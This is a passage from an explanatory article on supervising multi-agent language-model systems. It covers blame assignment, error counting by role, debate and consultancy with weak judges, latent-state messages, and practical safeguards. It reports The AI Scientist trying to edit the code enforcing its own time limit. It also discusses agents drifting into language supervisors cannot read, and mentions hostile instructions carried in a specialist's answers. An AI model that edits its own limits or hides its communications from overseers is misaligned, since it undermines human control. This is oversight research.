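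Experts also disagree about which agent is to blame for an error and at which step. Chen's annotators, working separately, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. The rules for assigning blame differ too. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent is supposed to check it, Chen and colleagues blame the second agent for missing the error. Under this rule, the York coordinator would be to blame if its instructions had told it to verify every reading, even though the specialist misread the clock.

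Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise the more basic objection that someone who only reads a finished transcript can't tell the cause of a failure from something that merely happened in the same run. They propose restoring the run to a saved point, changing one thing in the history and continuing. In the York run, a developer would replace "ten past ten" with "ten to two" and let the coordinator finish. If it then gave the right waiting time, the developer would have evidence that the clock reading caused the error. Because language models vary from run to run, the developer would need to repeat both the original and edited versions several times.

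A restored run can differ from the original if the saved files omit part of its state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test program that used no language model and whose tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed these differences. The saved files had omitted the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that as well, every copy matched the original.

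In Chen's experiment, re-running raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% at finding the step. That is a small gain for a method that requires a working copy of the whole system.

### Counting errors by role

A developer can measure each model's contribution directly on problems whose correct answers are known. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studies a chain in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor sees that answer and solves the problem, and a critic makes the final decision. After each stage, a program compares the answer with the correct one. It records a *repair* when a model corrects a wrong answer and a *harm* when a model changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

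The tests were multiple-choice questions on programming and logic, and from school examinations. On the examination questions, the planner's answer was wrong 7.4% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40.5% with GPT-4o. The next table shows what the later stages did.

| Model | Executor repairs | Executor harms | Critic repairs | Critic harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
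| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

Barrak describes these rates as totals across all the tests, but they fit only the examination questions, and only if every question is counted, including those with no error to correct. They therefore understate how well a model corrects errors. Combining them with the planners' error rates suggests that Claude, as executor, corrected about half of the wrong answers it received, Gemini about one in seven and GPT-4o about one in twelve. This comparison still favours Claude, because most of the errors it received came from GPT-4o, while GPT-4o mostly reviewed its own, and models often repeat their own mistakes.

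Barrak concludes that the planner matters most. The scoring rule makes this conclusion likely, because it counts an error against the planner whenever the first answer is wrong and no model repairs it. A question that all three models would get wrong therefore always counts against the planner.

The study also attributes large gains to a structured handoff between the models. On programming questions, an all-Claude chain scored 61.4% with a simple handoff and 97.6% with the structured one. But Claude's first answers as planner, written before any handoff, were already right 96.1% of the time, compared with 53.5% when it worked alone. Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than the handoff, probably the different instructions.

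The counting method is still useful for a questioning loop. Using a few hundred photographs with known answers, a developer could count how often the specialist was wrong, how often the coordinator caught the error, how often it rejected a correct answer, and how often it drew a wrong conclusion from correct answers. The developer could then use these counts to decide whether to replace the specialist or the coordinator. The method requires known answers, so it can't identify errors in live use.

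### A weak judge and a strong adviser

Oversight is harder when the questioner is less capable than the model it questions. Researchers study this with *consultancy*, in which a judge questions one adviser and then decides whether to accept its answer. In the standard version, the experimenter assigns the adviser an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time. In *open consultancy*, the adviser chooses the answer. Researchers usually compare consultancy with *debate*, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers in front of the judge.

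*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) examined the mistakes of human judges. In 52% of the mistakes under consultancy, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence from a dishonest adviser. The judges could ask for it, but with no opponent to mention the evidence, they often didn't know what to ask for.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced the people with language models and tested them on nine kinds of task. Some closely resemble a questioning loop, because the adviser had an article that the judge could not read. The adviser could quote from it, and a program checked that each quotation was real. Debate beat standard consultancy on every task. On the tasks with a hidden article, debate also beat a judge that answered without help, but not a judge that could read the article. On the other tasks,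 debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

Standard consultancy is a weak baseline, since a judge who always believes the adviser will be right only half the time. Open consultancy is closer to real use, because specialists usually try to give the right answer. The judges in Kenton's study were no better at detecting errors in open consultancy, where they accepted the adviser's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong.

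A judge that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones can make the result worse. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time on questions with two possible answers. The judge accepts 80% of the adviser's answers, regardless of whether they are right, and picks the other answer the rest of the time. The final answer is then right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), compared with 90% if the judge accepted every answer.

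These judges were models such as GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now long out of date. A stronger adviser can also mislead a judge more. In an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which lowered their accuracy because the advisers were defending assigned answers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy, using newer models. In both, an adviser solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. In debate, a critic running on the same model also said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

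| Task | Adviser and critic | Judge | Change when a critic took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge also checked its objections. In the two pairs without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked the solutions much less often after the critic had spoken. One independent criticism gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no difference. In preliminary tests with one model, letting the judge ask questions also had no significant effect on accuracy.

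Questions could still help a coordinator that can't see the input, despite that last result. Elasky's judges could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so they could check the adviser's work without asking anything. The York coordinator has nothing to check until the specialist answers.

People may benefit from debate more reliably than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made human judges more accurate. Hearing a single adviser changed their accuracy from 51.25% to 48.75%, which could easily be chance. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop could be chance. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement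 together instead of arguing. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but reduced those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. A coordinator with one specialist is too. The experiments suggest that such a questioner should rely on evidence it can check, or on a second specialist that can inspect the same input and challenge the first, rather than on how convincing the answers are.

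### Messages that people cannot read

Before a language model writes a word, it calculates long lists of numbers, called its *internal states*. A program can pass these directly to another model in place of a written message. This could save the time the models spend writing and reading, and it could preserve the specialist's uncertainty, which a sentence often loses. Evidence that it improves accuracy is still limited. *Latent-Lens*, for example, compared internal states with very short text replies, not with a full conversation.

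Zheng and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a model's internal states can contain information that its reply leaves out. They trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to use a small model's internal states to find the failing step in a log. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of short runs. When asked, the model named the right step at most 14.3% of the time. The model's accuracy rose to 30.2% when the team strengthened the connection between the parts that locate the error and those that write the answer.

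If the specialist sent numbers instead of text, a reviewer would have no sentence such as "the clock shows ten past ten" to compare with the photograph. A probe can recover some information, but only about what its developers trained it to detect. The specialist could also write a summary for people, but the coordinator would act on the numbers, and the summary might not match them. The reviewer would lose more than with Anthropic's encrypted advice, where readable text exists.

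Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents communicating only with one another may adapt their language until human supervisors can't understand it. They present this as a possible risk and report no test of how often it happens.

### Practical measures

Reid and colleagues wrote their guidance for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with support from the Australian government. Their central recommendation is to control what agents can do instead of trying to perfect their reasoning. Companies similarly allow only certain employees to approve large payments. According to Al-Refai and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act emphasises transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems.

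Researchers have tested only some of the measures that a developer might adopt.

| Measure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Log inputs and choices as well as outputs | Tested by Chen and colleagues and by Zhu and Pu; makes the source of a failure easier to find |
| Add an independent critic | Tested by Elasky and colleagues; depends on the critic and the judge |
| Return exact passages with answers | Used in several systems, but rarely tested separately |
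| Protect logs against later changes | Advised by Al-Refai and colleagues |
| Limit what each agent can access and do | Advised by Reid and colleagues |
| Require human approval for consequential actions | Advised by Reid and colleagues |
| Test the whole system in stages | Advised by Reid and colleagues |

Limiting access is sensible even without an experiment, because a specialist can't reveal a file it can't open. A hospital could give the specialist one patient's record for each task instead of the whole database. But the specialist may then lack a relevant fact, such as a relative's diagnosis in another file. The specialist's answers can also contain hostile instructions, so a coordinator should treat the answers as information and not as commands.

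Limits on an agent have to be outside its control. Reid and colleagues describe The AI Scientist, a system that ran its own experiments with few restrictions on its code. When some experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of speeding up the experiments.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system because agents that work well separately can fail together. In one of their invented examples, an agent that manages an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean the problem is solved and tells residents to use power normally. The sudden demand causes a second blackout. Both agents might pass separate tests, since the report is accurate and the announcement is a reasonable reading of it.

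They suggest starting with controlled scenarios, then moving to simulations, a closed environment and a small pilot, and going further only when the evidence is good enough. The early stages for a questioning system should include the specialist that the coordinator will actually use, not only a reliable stand-in like SDBench's gatekeeper.

Reid and colleagues discuss a weakness of human approval called *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially when it is usually right. People who only supervise may also lose the skill to notice mistakes. For example, a manager who approves a technical design based on cost and schedule may not be able to judge whether it is secure.

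An approval request should therefore include the evidence. If the York coordinator asked only "Buy a ticket for the 14:05?", the traveller would be likely to approve it quickly. The traveller could notice the error if the request also showed the clock from the photograph next to the reading of ten past ten. A developer could measure how well this works by inserting known errors into some requests and counting how many the reviewers catch.
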